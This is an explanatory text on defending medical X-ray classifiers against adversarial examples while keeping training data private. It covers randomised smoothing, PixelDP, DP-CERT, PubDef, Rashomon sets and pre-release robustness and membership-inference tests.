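Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, for perturbations up to a certain size. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an l2 norm below

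r = (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. In practice, the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

The table applies the formula to a 512 × 512 pixel X-ray with two possible labels. The last column shows how much the brightness of every pixel could change at once, in steps of 1/255.

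| Noise τ | Votes for the two labels | Certified radius r (l2) | Change in every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% and 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 steps |
| 0.25 | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.29 steps |
| 1 | 90% and 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 steps |
| 1 | 99% and 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 steps |

To certify an answer against a change of one step in every pixel, the hospital would have to add noise almost as strong as the difference between black and white. A network can average out some of this noise over neighbouring pixels, but faint signs of disease may disappear.

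The certificate holds even if the attacker has the weights, since it depends only on the votes. Smoothing a finished private model causes no further privacy loss, because it does not use the training records. But the protection requires the voting procedure, so another hospital that downloads the classifier and runs it once per image gets no certificate.

### PixelDP and private training

PixelDP, a method that Lecuyer and colleagues published in 2019, also produces certificates, and its name invites confusion with private training. It treats one image as the database and its pixels as the records. The model adds noise to the image or to a hidden layer whenever it answers, so that a small perturbation p can change the average score of any class k only slightly:

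E[f_k(x)] ≤ exp(ε_r) · E[f_k(x + p)] + δ_r.

With ε_r = 0.5 and δ_r = 0, the perturbation can change each average score by a factor of at most 1.65. If the leading class scores 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, an attack can at worst bring them to 0.42 and 0.33, so the leading class stays ahead. If the runner-up scores 0.3 instead, the worst case is 0.42 against 0.49, and the prediction can't be certified.

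Phan and colleagues point out that PixelDP does not protect the training data. Anyone who reads that a model has "ε = 0.5" should therefore check whether the guarantee compares two training sets or two versions of an input.

### Private training with certificates

Wu and colleagues' DP-CERT method combines both guarantees. It trains with DP-SGD on each image and its perturbed copies, then applies randomised smoothing at prediction time. The simplest version makes the copies by adding Gaussian noise to the image. Other versions use adversarial copies, penalise differences between the model's outputs for the original and the copies, or train directly for a larger certified radius.

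Training on noisy copies helps because the classifier receives only noisy images during smoothing. At τ = 0.25, the noise added to the X-ray has an l2 norm of about 128, which is 400 times the certified radius of 0.32 in the table. A classifier trained only on clean X-rays would probably misread many of the noisy ones, leaving the votes too divided for a useful certificate. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that standard private training does not produce strong certificates.

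On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT achieved up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the leading earlier method under the same privacy guarantee. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the accuracy is high enough for medical use.

The experiments also showed that images had larger certified radii where the model's output changed slowly with its input. Output changed more slowly in models trained with DP-CERT than in those trained with other private methods. This agrees with the earlier argument that a small perturbation does more damage when the model's gradients are large.

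### PubDef for withheld models

The second hospital does not publish its weights, so it can concentrate on attacks made with other people's models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, designed a defence for this situation. They assume that attackers have the weights of every public model for the task and can submit adversarial examples to the target, but cannot train or fine-tune their own model or run a query attack. The owner keeps the weights and training data secret and blocks query attacks by other means, such as limiting and monitoring queries.

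The paper describes the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a source model and an attack algorithm, and the owner tries to maximise accuracy. In a simple version, the owner trains a separate model against each possible attack and picks one at random for each image. With four public source models and PGD as the only algorithm, the best strategy gives an accuracy of 73.0%. Random choice works poorly because the chosen model was often trained against a different attack.

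A single model trained against all four attacks reached between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack. Its training loss is

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(x + pᵢ), y),

where pᵢ is the perturbation from attack i and πᵢ is the assumed probability that the attacker uses it. There is no known efficient way to find the best strategies for both sides in this version of the game. PubDef therefore uses simple rules, such as choosing one attack at random at each training step.

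The owner needs to train against only a few of the public models. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted these models into four groups by how they were trained: normally, adversarially in the l∞ norm, adversarially in the l2 norm, or to withstand corruptions such as blur. One model from each group was enough on CIFAR-10, and three models were enough on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where l2-trained models were hard to find. Using up to 24 models raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. But leaving out the l2-trained model reduced accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained model reduced it by 31.7 points.

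PubDef also takes less compute than ordinary adversarial training because the source models never change, so the owner can make all the adversarial examples in advance. The researchers estimate that 50 passes over the data take about half as long.

The main test covered all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, and the reported accuracy is under the most successful combination. The adversarially trained models in the table are the best public ones with the same architecture as PubDef.

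| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: worst attack | CIFAR-100: no attack | CIFAR-100: worst attack | ImageNet: no attack | ImageNet: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 62%. Most of the attacks were new to the PubDef models, which had trained only on PGD examples from three or four sources. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks used in training, and the worst unfamiliar attack lowered accuracy by another 7.6 points. This loss may be small partly because perturbations from different sources resemble one another. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on adversarially trained models in the same norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24,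 compared with about 0.02 typically expected for random perturbations of images that size.

The comparison with adversarial training is probably biased in PubDef's favour. The adversarially trained ImageNet model, by Salman and colleagues, is public, and the attackers' robust source models came from the same public collection. The attacks lowered its accuracy by 26.8 points, about as much as white-box attacks lowered the accuracy of robust models from Salman's group, so at least one source model may have been closely related to the target. An adversarially trained classifier that a hospital built independently and kept private might keep more than 36% accuracy.

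### Attacks that PubDef does not stop

PubDef provides no protection once its own weights are public. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the first hospital should not use it as the main defence for the classifier it publishes. The second hospital would also lose the protection if it installed the classifier on devices from which others could extract the weights.

Query attacks also remain effective. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries with the Square attack, which tries random changes and checks the target's scores, reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to every input raised this to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker who knows about the noise could repeat each query and average the answers to cancel it, so the 79.8% may overstate the protection against such an attacker.

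Source models published later are a more direct concern for the second hospital. The 24 public models included normally and robustly trained ones but no differentially private ones, and the kind of training mattered most in choosing sources. A newly published private classifier could therefore be a fifth kind of source. The second hospital should test whether adversarial examples made with it fool the hospital's own model and, if they do, retrain with it as an additional source. Attackers with enough money could also train a source model in secret. The experiments considered only perturbations limited in the l∞ norm.

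If the second hospital also wants a privacy guarantee, PubDef should combine well with DP-SGD. The adversarial copies of an X-ray depend only on that X-ray and on public models, so the hospital can average the gradients from those copies and clip the result. This would avoid the computation needed to attack the private model at each step, although the paper does not test the combination.

### Using a different model from the published one

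The publishing hospital can also protect its own patients by using a different classifier from the one it releases. Attackers then have to rely on transfer, and the hospital can apply PubDef with the published classifier as one of the source models. This does not protect other organisations that download the published one.

A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one, for instance within 1 to 3 percentage points of its accuracy. If an attack on one model comes to light, the owner can switch to another from the set without retraining. Hsu and colleagues studied how much such a switch can help.

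Replacing the attacked model helps only if the replacement disagrees with it on the attacked inputs. The error rate on those inputs can fall by at most the share on which the two models disagree. If an attack fools the first classifier on 80% of X-rays and the replacement gives a different answer on 10% of the altered images, the replacement still misreads at least 70%. For linear models, the damage depends on the angle between the two sets of weights, as in the earlier account of gradient alignment.

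In experiments with small decision trees, the trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's tended to be the most accurate on inputs altered to fool the best tree. The researchers also argue that attacking many diverse models at once is difficult and sometimes impossible, and their decision tree tests support this. Diversity may protect image classifiers less well, since Liu and colleagues made attacks transfer better by using several networks together. Changing only the random seed adds little diversity, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with digit networks. Starting from a different public base model would probably help more.

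Publishing many diverse models increases leakage of the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately from diverse trees than from trees that resembled the best one. Each tree reveals slightly different information about the data, and combining them cancels some of their errors. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a diverse set internally and limiting how many models outsiders see.

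It also argues that publishing such a set reveals little about whether any one record was in the training data, because changing a few records hardly changes the set. This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy. If a model belongs to the set only when a particular patient's record is in the training data, its presence in the published set proves that the record was used, however similar the sets are otherwise.

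If a hospital uses DP-SGD to train several models on the same patients, it must add up the ε of every model whose weights or answers outsiders can see, including any it only offers online. Outsiders learn nothing from a reserve model until the hospital uses it where they can see its answers.

### Tests before release

Cresswell advises developers to rank their goals and choose measurements before they build a model, then measure the effect of each change on all the goals. For a private classifier, this means deciding in advance how much accuracy, robustness and added transfer risk are acceptable, and running at least these tests:

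- White-box robustness. Run PGD at several perturbation sizes, together with an attack that needs no gradients, and check for signs of gradient masking. Include an ordinary model of the same accuracy for comparison.
- Transfer. Make adversarial examples on the candidate and on existing public models, and try them on withheld classifiers with their owners' consent. Also add the candidate to a group of existing source models, since attackers can combine them.
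- Membership inference. Attack the candidate with both the original and perturbed versions of training images, particularly after adversarial training.
- Certificates. If the hospital recommends smoothing, report certified accuracy at several radii, along with the noise level and the number of copies per image.

The number of X-rays the hospital needs depends on how small a difference in transfer rates it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 160 X-rays per source model if the rates are 30% and 45%, but about 9,700 if they are 45% and 47%. Using the same X-rays for both source models usually reduces these numbers.

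A membership test can expose a mistake, although it cannot prove that the privacy guarantee holds. Suppose the hospital decides at random whether to include each test record in training. At ε = 2, ignoring δ, an attack with a 0.1% false-alarm rate should identify at most about 0.74% of the included records, which is exp(2) times the false-alarm rate. The earlier limit of 5.5% was higher because it applied to replacing one record with another. If a large test identified 10%, the hospital would have to look for an error in the code or the accounting, such as clipping perturbed copies separately.

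Test results on private X-rays can cause privacy loss that ε does not cover, even if the X-rays were not in the training set. To avoid this, the robustness and transfer tests can use public X-rays, provided they resemble the images the classifier will read in practice.
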